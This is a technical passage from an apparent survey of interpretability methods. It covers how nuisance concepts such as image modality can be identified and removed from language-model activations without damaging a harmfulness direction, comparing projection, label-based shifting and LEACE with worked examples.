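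There may also be no single vector whose subtraction removes the nuisance. Suppose a request with harmfulness c produces the activation (c(1 + s), s), where s is 0 for text and 1 for an image, and c is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. The text versions are then at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the image versions at (0, 1) and (4, 1). Changing from text to image shifts the harmless request by (0, 1) and the harmful one by (2, 1). Subtracting the average shift, (1, 1), puts the image versions at (−1, 0) and (3, 0), and neither matches its text version. A nonlinear encoder can still recover c exactly by dividing the first coordinate of the original activation by one plus the second.

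A single direction is enough only if the image has the same effect on every activation. The effect is the same if activations are a linear function of the concepts, as most identifiability results for language models assume.

### Separate datasets for separate concepts

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, do without pairs. They start from one large base dataset and several filtered ones, such as a collection of images and the subset that shows dark red objects. They treat a concept as a vector a in a hidden space, where all inputs z with the same value b of the concept satisfy a·z = b. Filtering is imprecise, so an input is most likely to pass if a·z is close to b, and the chance falls off along a bell curve of width σ. Comparing how common an input is in the two datasets then gives

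log p_filtered(z) − log p_base(z) = −(a·z − b)²/(2σ²) + constant

Because the base distribution cancels, it doesn't matter how harm and modality are correlated in the base data, as long as the filter depends only on the chosen concept. Such correlations can still affect a difference of means, because every correlation in the base data carries over to the filtered group.

Filters often select for more than one concept. For example, a developer who takes images from a family photo collection filters for harmlessness as well as modality. The theorem allows this, provided that for any two concepts, one dataset is filtered for the first but not the second, and another for the second but not the first. The concepts must also be linearly independent, and the values selected must vary enough between datasets. Under these conditions, n + 2 datasets are usually enough to identify n concepts. Earlier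 results required roughly as many datasets as the hidden space has dimensions. For five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space, that means seven datasets instead of about 1,000.

The result identifies each concept's value for every input, up to its scale and zero point and the order of the concepts. The coordinates of the hidden space remain ambiguous up to a linear transformation, which can change the angles between vectors. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the angle between harm and modality, which an orthogonal projection depends on.

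The theorem also doesn't determine how activations move. The vector a measures a concept, as a probe's weights do. Many different shifts would raise the measured modality by one and leave the measured harm unchanged, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them because it covers only the span of the chosen concepts. Rajendran and colleagues suggest finding the shift by averaging over varied pairs, but the average still includes any difference that occurs in every pair.

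They tested the theorem on artificial data with at most four concepts and eight hidden dimensions, and recovered the concept values well. In their experiment with the language model LLaMA, they assumed that the model already represented truthfulness linearly, so the experiment didn't test whether filtered datasets would have identified that concept.

### Pairs that differ in several concepts

It is often hard to find pairs that differ in exactly one way, but easy to find pairs that differ in several. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairs with several differences can be enough to identify concepts. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a learned list. A sparse shift autoencoder instead describes the difference between the two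 activations in a pair, so it doesn't have to represent concepts that stay the same. For example, a pink, round, matte frame and a grey, round, metallic one differ in colour and material, so the autoencoder doesn't have to represent their shape.

Minimising the reconstruction error alone would leave the directions ambiguous up to any invertible linear mixing. Requiring sparsity resolves this. Suppose half the pairs differ only in modality and half only in harm. The true directions give the shortest description because they need only one number for each pair, while directions that mix the two concepts need two for at least some pairs. If modality and harm both changed in every pair, by unrelated amounts, the true directions would also need two numbers and would have no advantage.

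The theorem therefore requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs change the first and not the second, and some do the reverse. With more than two concepts, most of them can still change in every pair, and their changes can be correlated. The activations must also depend linearly on the concepts, the concepts' directions must be linearly independent, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously. Modality doesn't meet the last condition if it is simply on or off. When all the conditions hold, the method recovers the concepts' directions up to scale and order. Unlike the vectors in the filtered-dataset result, these directions describe how activations move, so a developer could subtract them. The method doesn't label the directions, so someone still has to find out which one is modality.

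Joshi and colleagues tested their method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. In practice, they had to replace the sparsity requirement with an approximation and use a list much longer than the unknown number of concepts. They measured how well the recovered dimensions correlated with the true concepts, where 1 is a perfect score. On word pairs with correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 and a public set of ordinary sparse autoencoders scored 0.58. On a dataset about refusal, which is closer to the safety case, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61. A probe trained with labels reached 0.90 on that dataset, so for now a developer who has labels for the nuisance should use them.

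### What a model's predictions determine

Another approach is to study how much a language model's outputs reveal about its activations. The model gives each possible next token y a probability that depends on the dot product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the final activation for the text x and g(y) is a vector for the token. Multiplying all the activations by an invertible matrix M and adjusting the token vectors to compensate leaves every dot product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged.

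*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proved that if two models give the same probabilities for every text, their final activations match up to an invertible linear transformation within the subspace that affects the predictions. A linear property that lies within that subspace, such as whether a linear probe can tell what language a text is in, therefore holds either for all models with the same predictions or for none of them. Outside the subspace, the activations can differ in any way, even non-linearly.

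Invertible linear maps don't generally preserve angles. The matrix that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) keeps (1, 0) fixed but sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), so two perpendicular directions end up at 45 degrees. If these directions represent modality and harm, projecting out modality would leave the harm direction intact in the original model but damage it in the transformed one, even though the two models behaved identically before the edit. Behaviour alone therefore can't determine whether an orthogonal projection is safe.

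The theorem applies to the final layer of models that have the same vocabulary and make exactly the same predictions. Two real models meet these conditions only approximately. Marconato and colleagues point out that real models are more regular than the theorem guarantees. Differences between related words often look parallel in simple plots of the whole space, which suggests that training favours some of the equivalent solutions over others.

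Most of these results assume continuous concepts, which doesn't suit a factor like modality. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I PREDICT THEREFORE I AM*, assume discrete concepts and allow for texts that don't fully reveal them. They show that a final activation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket contains the log-probability of every possible combination of concepts given the text. The approximation requires varied token vectors and a nearly unambiguous relation between texts and concepts, and no single token may change the probabilities too much. If two inputs differ only in one yes-or-no concept, their activations differ along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on how certain the concept is in each input. A clear photograph and a blurred one may therefore need corrections of different lengths.

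The matrix A mixes all the combinations, and Liu and colleagues leave separating individual concepts to future work. They tested the theory on 27 sets of word pairs in several families of language models. A probe trained on one concept responded strongly to that concept's direction and weakly to the other 26. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because they trained each probe on the same pairs that defined its concept's direction, and unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

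### Are steering vectors non-identifiable?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that when adding a vector steers a model as intended, infinitely many other vectors would have worked equally well. If so, successful steering is weaker evidence that the vector represents the concept than researchers often assume.

Their proof approximates the model's later layers by a linear function. Adding αv to an activation changes the outputs by about αJv, where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the sensitivity of every output to every coordinate of the activation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ that J sends to zero. Then

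J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but it is not clear that such a v₀ exists. A language model has perhaps 50,000 outputs and a few thousand activation coordinates, so J can easily be sensitive to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J is not sensitive to every direction, because activations from 200 prompts varied along only 57 to 139 directions. But if each prompt contributed one activation, 200 prompts could not have shown more than 199 directions. Their test also measures the directions in which activations vary, not the directions that affect the output. They acknowledge that they have not proved the two are the same.

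The Jacobian J also differs from prompt to prompt, and the proof needs a single nonzero vector v₀ that J sends to zero for every prompt. Such a vector may not exist. If one prompt makes the outputs insensitive only to the first coordinate and another makes them insensitive only to the second, J sends some nonzero vector to zero for each prompt, but the two prompts have no such vector in common.

The proof gives no guarantee beyond the linear approximation. For example, an output that equals the square of a coordinate has zero sensitivity to that coordinate at 0, but adding 3 to the coordinate changes the output by 9. The paper leaves the non-linear case to future work. The conclusion holds exactly for some models, such as GPT-2. Every later layer in GPT-2 first subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates, so adding the same number to all of them has no effect. The models in the experiments,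 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, do not subtract the average.

In the main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered each model towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, first with v and then with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to it. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

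This is a weak test because a random vector would barely change a politeness score even if the model responded equally to every direction and J sent no direction to zero. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction.

A second experiment used perpendicular vectors as long as v itself and measured the change in the model's raw next-token scores. These vectors moved the scores by 54% to 105% as much as v did, so the model was sensitive to them too. The paper stresses that v and v plus the perpendicular vector gave more similar scores than v and an unrelated random vector. The ratio of the first difference to the second was 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. A model that responded equally to all directions would give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, because v plus the perpendicular vector is one vector length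 from v, while an unrelated vector of equal length is √2 lengths away. Qwen's ratios are close to this value, but Llama's are lower, which suggests some difference in sensitivity between directions.

Two other results are hard to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, the difference of means and the first principal component pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but their effects differed by a d of only 0.19. A principal component's sign is arbitrary, so the reverse vector would have been equally valid. If either sign is acceptable and the effects are still similar, probably neither vector changed the measured sentiment much. In a test across several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but more spread in the scores normally makes d smaller.

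The paper's warning still holds if narrowed to the claim that successful steering doesn't show that a model itself uses the added vector to represent the concept. A developer who averages the differences between paired activations doesn't rely on outputs in this way, because that average depends only on the activations, not on whether later layers respond to all of it.

Two vectors that steer identically can have different effects when a developer projects them out. The effect of steering depends on how the vector affects later layers, but the effect of projection also depends on how much of the vector each activation already contains. Suppose an activation has three coordinates: modality, harm, and a third that has no effect on later layers but is 3 for harmful requests. Adding v = (1, 0, 0) or v′ = (1, 0, 1) has the same effect on the outputs. The table shows the result of projecting out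 each vector.

| Request | Before | v projected out | v′ projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, harmless | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Text, harmful | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) | (−1.5, 1, 1.5) |
| Image, harmless | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| Image, harmful | (1, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) | (−1, 1, 1) |

Projecting out v removes modality and changes nothing else, but no steering experiment could have distinguished v from v′. Projecting out v′ leaves half of the gap between text and images. It also puts the modality coordinate of each harmful request 1.5 below that of the harmless request in the same format, so later layers that use this coordinate to detect images now respond to harm.

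### Questions to ask of a dataset

Developers can check most of the assumptions behind these theorems before they estimate anything. For removing the effect of images while keeping harmfulness, the questions are:

1. Are there inputs where modality changes and harm stays the same? If not, no method can separate the two without further assumptions.
2. Are there inputs where harm changes and modality stays the same, among texts and among images? Methods that use pairs with several differences need these as well.
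3. What else changes every time modality does? Length, explicitness and the source of the data are likely candidates. Anything on this list will count as part of the nuisance, however many examples there are.
4. Which nuisance features never change? A set of pairs that uses only blank grey pictures identifies the effect of blank grey pictures. Photographs, screenshots and drawings each need examples.
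5. Does every combination occur? If the data contain no harmful images, the correction for them is an extrapolation from harmless ones.
6. Is the shift the same for all inputs? The developer can average it separately for harmful and harmless requests, and for clear and ambiguous images. If the averages differ by more than sampling error, a single vector will not fit them all.
7. If the data come from filtered collections, what did each filter select for? For any two concepts, at least one collection should select for the first and not the second, and at least one the reverse. The total number of collections, including an unfiltered one, should exceed the number of concepts by two or more.
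8. Does the evidence for the direction come from activations or only from steering? If only from steering, the developer doesn't yet know what projecting it out will delete.

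## How overlap between directions sets the cost of removal

Suppose a developer knows the exact unit vector u for a protected concept, such as harm, and the exact unit vector v for a nuisance factor, such as modality. How much removing v damages the protected concept then depends on how much u and v overlap. The usual measure of overlap is their cosine, ρ = u·v, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 or −1 for vectors on the same line.

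### Deleting one direction while keeping another

Orthogonal projection replaces u with u − ρv. The squared length of the result is

1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

so u keeps a length of √(1 − ρ²). An oblique projection can keep all of u, but it has to stretch something else. To prove this, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, split u into a part along v and a part along s, a unit vector perpendicular to v:

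u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·s

If a linear map P keeps u and deletes v, applying it to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²)·Ps, and therefore

Ps = u/√(1 − ρ²)

The input s has length 1 and its output has length 1/√(1 − ρ²), so every such map amplifies at least one input by that factor. The best map amplifies no input by more than that, and it can also leave every vector perpendicular to both u and v unchanged.

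| Cosine ρ | Angle | Length of u after orthogonal projection | Score of u on a fixed probe with weights u | Least amplification if u is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 | 0.02 | 7.09 |

Both losses are small for moderate overlap and rise steeply as the two directions become nearly parallel. The projection turns u as well as shortening it, so the fixed probe's score falls to 1 − ρ², a bigger drop than the change in length suggests. In the earlier example on squared paper, the cosine was −0.89, and the score of the harmful text request fell from 2 to 0.4.

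A developer can also settle for something in between. Suppose the map amplifies no input by more than K, leaves a remainder of v no longer than ε, and moves u by no more than δ. Samanta and colleagues show that

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9, a map that deletes v completely and amplifies nothing must move u by at least 0.56. If the developer tolerates an amplification of 2, the minimum falls to 0.13. Orthogonal projection amplifies nothing but moves u by 0.9, so it is far from the best choice for keeping u in place.

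### A worked example

Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so that ρ = 0.6. The two projections are

```
Orthogonal            Oblique

 0.64  −0.48          1  −0.75
−0.48   0.36          0   0
```

Both projections send v to (0, 0). The orthogonal projection sends u to (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, and the oblique projection leaves u at (1, 0). The orthogonal projection leaves s = (0.8, −0.6) unchanged, while the oblique projection sends it to (1.25, 0).

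Amplification matters because activations also contain noise. Suppose the noise has the same spread σ in every direction. After the oblique projection, the noise in the first coordinate is its original noise minus 0.75 times the second coordinate's noise, and this combined noise has a spread of 1.25σ. The harm signal is still 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.8/σ. After the orthogonal projection, the signal is 0.8 and the noise is still σ, which gives the same ratio. This fits Holstege and colleagues' theorem that a retrained classifier makes the same predictions after either projection.

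The difference does affect a frozen readout. The oblique projection keeps the average score of harmful requests at the value the threshold was set for, but it spreads the individual scores more widely. At ρ = 0.99 the spread would be seven times as wide, and even a correctly placed threshold would be of little use.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the oblique projection amplifies only the variation along s. If topic or length moves activations along s, the projection does more damage than the table suggests. Even a large amplification may do no damage if little besides harm moves activations in that direction.

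### The readout matters too

For a linear readout with weights w, orthogonal projection changes the response to u from w·u to

w·u − ρ(w·v)

The damage equals the overlap multiplied by the readout's sensitivity to the nuisance. In the worked example, a probe with weights (1, −0.75) does not respond to v, so the projection leaves its response to u at 1.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers how to read many concepts accurately from one activation. The weights that measure a concept (its probe vector) must be nearly perpendicular to the directions along which the other concepts move activations (their representation vectors). The representation vectors themselves can overlap heavily. For example, one can start with nearly perpendicular vectors, then add three times a common vector to every representation vector and three times a different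 common vector to every probe vector. Any two representation vectors then have a cosine of about 0.9, but each probe still measures its own concept almost perfectly. Projecting out one concept's representation vector would shorten the others to 0.44 of their length but barely change their probe readings.

This arrangement requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that different concepts must have nearly perpendicular representation vectors if all the representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate. A developer protecting one particular probe can compute w·v. The rest of the network contains many readouts, most of them unknown, and for those the cosine between u and v is a useful warning.

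### Superposition makes overlap normal

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than that. Superposition means packing more features (properties of the input that a network represents) into a space than it has dimensions, which forces their directions to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in small networks that compressed five features into two numbers and then reconstructed them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Projecting out one feature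 of a regular pentagon would leave its two neighbours with 95% of their length and the other two with 59%.

Packing many features into few dimensions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the readouts of overlapping features respond as well. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how this interference grows as a network packs more features into each dimension. Rare features seldom interfere because they seldom occur together. These toy networks end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so they can discard negative interference. Opposite directions are therefore well suited to storing two features that rarely occur together.

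Overlap between unrelated concepts can be much smaller in a large model. In 4,096 dimensions, projecting out one random direction typically shortens another by about 0.01%. Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a network needs to store m features when at most k are present at once and all the readouts are linear. About k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. The total number of features can therefore be very large, but doubling the number present at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

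Small overlaps add up when a developer removes many directions. Deleting k of d dimensions removes, on average, k/d of an unrelated vector's squared length. In Karam and Campbell's speaker-verification system, this fraction was up to a third, which may partly explain why projection worked poorly there.

Researchers disagree about where superposition occurs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for some of its best-known evidence, the neurons in an early image classifier that seemed to respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons in a language model contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Both results concern single neurons, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer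 MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Developers usually edit activations there, so overlap remains a concern even if individual neurons turn out not to mix unrelated concepts.

### Two concepts on one axis

At ρ = −1 the required amplification is infinite, because v = −u and any linear map that sends v to zero also sends u to zero.

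Samanta and colleagues measured the damage in this case with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input. Each input had 16 features, each present 10% of the time with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network compressed them into four numbers and passed its outputs through a ReLU. The researchers fixed the compressing half so that the directions of two features, A and B, had a chosen cosine, and trained the other half. They trained 1,500 models at 15 cosines between 0 and −1, and compared ways of removing B on another 30 models in which A and B were exact opposites.

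Before any edit, the mean squared error on A in those 30 models was 0.020. Projecting out B's direction raised it to 0.046, and LEACE raised it to 0.044. Always outputting zero would give an error of about 0.041, so after either edit the output for A was no better than that. The projection also damaged other outputs, because with 16 features in four dimensions, B overlaps with many of them. A accounted for only about a third of the error that the projection added across the 15 outputs other than B's.

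Retraining only the part of the network that computes the outputs, with the activations left unchanged, removed B from the model's outputs without harming A. The output for B no longer distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it (its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50), and the error on A stayed at 0.020. But B was still present in the activations, where a new linear probe detected it with an AUC of 0.87. Restoring one number, the constant added to B's output, brought that output's AUC back to 0.82. This kind of edit can therefore correct a frozen readout, but B remains recoverable.

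The researchers had imposed the opposite directions in these models, so they also tested how often training produces them. They trained 1,200 models with no fixed parts and counted those in which A and B had a cosine below −0.9. When A and B occurred independently, 13 of 240 models (5%) met this criterion, compared with about 4% expected for randomly oriented pairs in the same mix of model sizes. When the data never contained A and B together, 116 of 240 (48%) met it. Keeping them apart also made both features slightly rarer, so the separation may not be the only cause. Concepts that seldom occur together in training are therefore good candidates for a check. Harmful requests with images may be one such combination, although an experiment with 16 synthetic features can't establish that large models store them this way.

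### Why the ordinary angle can mislead

The ordinary cosine predicts exactly how much orthogonal projection shortens u, because both use the same geometry. It is less clear whether the cosine also measures how separate two concepts are in the model's computation. The result of Marconato and colleagues implies that two models can make identical predictions while the angles between their concepts differ.

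Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that only rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines. Attention heads, which compare tokens with one another, also allow compensating transformations like those at the final layer, so angles inside a head depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The transformations inside a head don't affect the residual stream. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, which is all a developer needs to predict how a projection will affect it. A claim about how models in general arrange concepts requires evidence that the angles are stable across training runs.

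In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) choose a geometry based on what concepts mean. They measure angles with a causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because one word can't undergo both.

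To find one, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The covariance matrix C records how the word vectors, which the model multiplies with the final activation to predict the next word, vary together. One causal inner product replaces the usual a·b with

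aᵀC⁻¹b

This is equivalent to stretching and squeezing the space until the word vectors vary equally in every direction (whitening), then measuring angles in the ordinary way.

The directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) show how much difference this can make. If word vectors vary along u and along v by independent amounts, each with variance 1, then

```
C                     C⁻¹

1.36   0.48            1      −0.75
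0.48   0.64           −0.75    2.125
```

and uᵀC⁻¹v = 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The ordinary cosine is 0.6, but the causal one is 0. Projecting out v in the whitened space and converting back gives the oblique projection of the worked example. It still amplifies s by 1.25, but in this case all the variation along s comes from u, so the amplification merely restores the signal to its full size. (Activations are on the other side of the dot product from word vectors, so the matching formula for them uses C instead of C⁻¹.)

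Park and colleagues tested this geometry on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, but related concepts, such as verb forms, visibly overlapped. Adding the male-to-female direction to an activation made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the relative likelihood of "king" and "King". The method covers only the final layer, and the theory leaves one free scale per dimension, with no principle for setting it. It also defines concepts by pairs of single words. Nguyen and Leng object that truthfulness has no such pair, and harmfulness probably doesn't either.

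Golechha and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*. They applied the whitening to concepts that should not be perpendicular, and these also looked roughly perpendicular. Words for joy had no particular position on the sadness axis, though one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Categories made of random objects looked perpendicular too, as did real categories in a model with random, untrained word vectors. Whitening pushes word vectors apart whatever they mean, and random directions in 2,048 dimensions already have cosines of only about 0.02. A near-zero cosine after whitening is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts separate. Overlaps that remain after whitening are more informative, such as those that *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found between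 related languages.

### What a small cosine does and does not show

If the ordinary cosine between u and v is 0.1, removing v by orthogonal projection leaves u with 99.5% of its length. This is guaranteed only for the true directions, and sampling noise usually makes the overlap between estimated directions look smaller than it is. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.87 with its true direction and the errors are unrelated, a true overlap of 0.6 will appear as about 0.45.

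A small cosine also says nothing about statistical dependence, which makes complete erasure costly even when the two directions are perpendicular.

A protected concept may need more than one direction. Suppose requests about weapons move activations by (0.8, 0.6), requests about fraud move them by (0.8, −0.6), and the nuisance direction is (0, 1). The average harm direction is (0.8, 0), which is perpendicular to the nuisance direction. But projecting out the nuisance direction turns both shifts into (0.8, 0). A probe for harm in general would still work, but later computations could no longer distinguish weapons requests from fraud requests.

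Even when u is a single direction and survives intact, removing v can do damage, because the model may use v to cancel noise. Suppose an activation is (h + t, m + t), where h is harm, m is modality and t is an effect of the topic. Harm moves activations along u = (1, 0) and modality moves them along v = (0, 1), so the cosine between the two directions is 0. On text, where m is 0, a probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first recovers h exactly. Projecting out v leaves only h + t, so a harmless request on an alarming topic can get the same score as a harmful request on a dull one.

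## Choosing a removal operation

The last example had activations of the form (h + t, m + t), where h is harm, m is modality and t is an effect of the topic. Projecting out the modality direction (0, 1) left a probe unable to distinguish harm from an alarming topic. Subtracting (0, 1) from the image activations avoids this problem. Each image activation becomes (h + t, t), the same as its text version, and the probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first still recovers h. The table gives that probe's scores when h and t are each 0 or 1. The probe flags scores above 0.5.

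| Request | Text, before | Image, before | Both, after subtraction from images | Both, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, dull topic | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, alarming topic | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, dull topic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, alarming topic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both operations move activations along the same direction, but by different amounts. Subtraction uses the developer's knowledge of which inputs are images to move every image by one unit. Projection moves each activation by its own second coordinate, m + t, without using that knowledge, so it deletes the topic effect along with the modality.

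Most linear methods for removing a single direction have the form

x′ = x − (g·(x − μ))·d, with g·d = 1

Here μ is the average activation, d is the direction in which the edit moves activations, and the weights g determine how far each one moves. In an orthogonal projection, d and g differ only in length. The main question for the methods that follow is how to choose g.

### Shifting by a known label

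Anyone who knows which group an activation came from can reverse centering by adding the group's average back. Centering therefore loses no information within a group, and a readout retrained with the group label as an extra input can do as well as before. Only readouts that are frozen or don't receive the label can get worse. Projection is irreversible because it maps any two activations that differ by a multiple of d to the same point, and knowing the label doesn't help separate them.

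A vision-language system normally knows whether a prompt contains an image, so it can use the label at run time. EleutherAI, the research group where some of LEACE's creators work, has derived the smallest edit of this kind, which it calls Oracle LEACE:

x′ = x + Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (E[Z] − z)

Here z is the input's label, Σ_XZ contains the covariances between activation coordinates and labels, Σ_ZZ contains those among the labels, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse even for matrices that have none. The formula predicts the activation from the label by linear regression, subtracts the prediction, and restores the overall average. If the label only names a group, the prediction is the group's average and the edit is ordinary centering. With two groups, a difference of means δ and a share p of inputs with z = 1, it reduces to

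x′ = x + (p − z)δ

If half the inputs are images and half are texts, this edit shifts image activations by −½δ and text activations by +½δ. Of all the edits that remove all linear information about the label, it changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

The smallest edit is a poor choice for a readout trained on text, because it moves the texts too. In the example, every text score would fall by half a unit, which would put harmful texts on the threshold, and the probe would no longer flag them. Adding the same constant to every activation doesn't affect linear guardedness, so the developer can leave the texts where they were and subtract the whole of δ from the images. This doubles the mean squared change, but it moves the images to the region where the probe was trained. If the harmful share differs between the modalities, the developer should subtract the shift measured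 within each harm label, because δ then includes some of the difference between harmful and harmless inputs.

Label-aware editing can also make the nuisance easier for a non-linear classifier to detect. Suppose an activation is a single number that equals 1 for 40% of texts and 60% of images, and 0 otherwise. The best guess at the modality is right 60% of the time. Subtracting the difference of means, 0.2, from the images' activations gives both groups a mean of 0.4. But the images now have the values −0.2 and 0.8 while the texts still have 0 and 1, so a non-linear classifier can identify the modality from the value every time.

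In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the removed concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends the method mainly for frozen models, which cannot learn the artefacts. An edit that uses only the activation, like LEACE, cannot add information about the label. The artefacts matter little when the removed concept is modality, because a vision-language model has to detect that it has received an image.

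When labels are missing at run time, a nonlinear edit can still come close to the edit that uses them. EleutherAI has also derived the least-squares edit among all functions of the activation. The regression argument still holds with the label replaced by its probability given the activation. If activations fully determine the modality, that probability is always 0 or 1, and the result is the same as with the true label. Otherwise, the edit depends on a well-calibrated estimate of the probability, which is much harder to obtain than an average.

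### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest edit that consists of a linear map plus a constant and needs no label at run time. It uses the fact that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess (linear guardedness) exactly when the class averages are equal. If the averages differ by δ, a classifier that starts from the best constant guess and adds a small weight along δ reduces its cross-entropy loss, to first order, in proportion to |δ|².

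A third equivalent condition is zero covariance between every activation coordinate and every label. This condition is the most convenient for designing an edit, because a linear map P turns the covariance Σ_XZ into PΣ_XZ. *LEACE* proves that the edited activations are linearly guarded exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. For two groups, every column is a multiple of δ, so P must satisfy Pδ = 0. For k groups, P has to remove at most k − 1 directions.

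Guardedness constrains the kernel of P but not its range, the subspace in which the outputs lie. Earlier work assumed that the edit should be an orthogonal projection because it finds the nearest point in a given subspace, but a different subspace may be closer to the data.

For two groups, d must be δ, and the mean squared change is |δ|² times the variance of g·x. So the best g is the one with the least variance among those that satisfy g·δ = 1:

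g = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Apart from scale, these are the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for telling two groups apart. The choice of g doesn't depend on how one measures the length of δ, which is why a single solution is optimal for every measure of distance based on an inner product.

The general formula, for any number of groups, is

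r(x) = x − W⁺ P_WΣ W (x − E[X])

The matrix W whitens the data, and P_WΣ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, the directions in whitened space that correlate with the label. LEACE centers and whitens the activation, projects it onto these directions, converts the result back to the original units and subtracts it from the original activation.

In the running example, with h, m and t independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, g is (−0.5, 1). The first coordinate gives some evidence about the topic, and LEACE uses it to leave part of the topic effect in the second coordinate. The mean squared change to the activations is 0.375 for LEACE, 0.5 for an orthogonal projection that also keeps the overall average, and 0.25 for Oracle LEACE.

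### What minimal change does not promise

A removal operation can change activations only slightly on average and still completely erase a protected concept. In the example, LEACE changes the harm direction from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), which halves the fixed probe's response to harm. The four requests in the table now score −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, so the probe flags none of them. Harmless requests on alarming topics still get the same score as harmful requests on dull ones, as they did after the orthogonal projection.

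Concepts that vary little are particularly exposed, because mean squared distance counts variance and ignores meaning. For two groups, LEACE's mean squared change is

|δ|² · (p(1 − p) + 1/D²)

where D is the distance between the group averages in units of the spread within groups, measured along g. The first term is the change that Oracle LEACE makes. The second comes from variation within the groups, and it is small for a factor as easy to detect as modality. In the running example it is 0.125. If harm had a tenth of its present effect, so that activations were (0.1h + t, m + t), it would fall to about 0.0025. Yet the edited activation would contain only 0.1h + t, from which no linear probe can separate harmful from harmless requests. The original activations allowed a perfect separation within each modality.

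Samanta and colleagues point out that LEACE's guarantee doesn't extend to other tasks. In their autoencoders, removing one of two opposite features with LEACE roughly doubled the error on the other.

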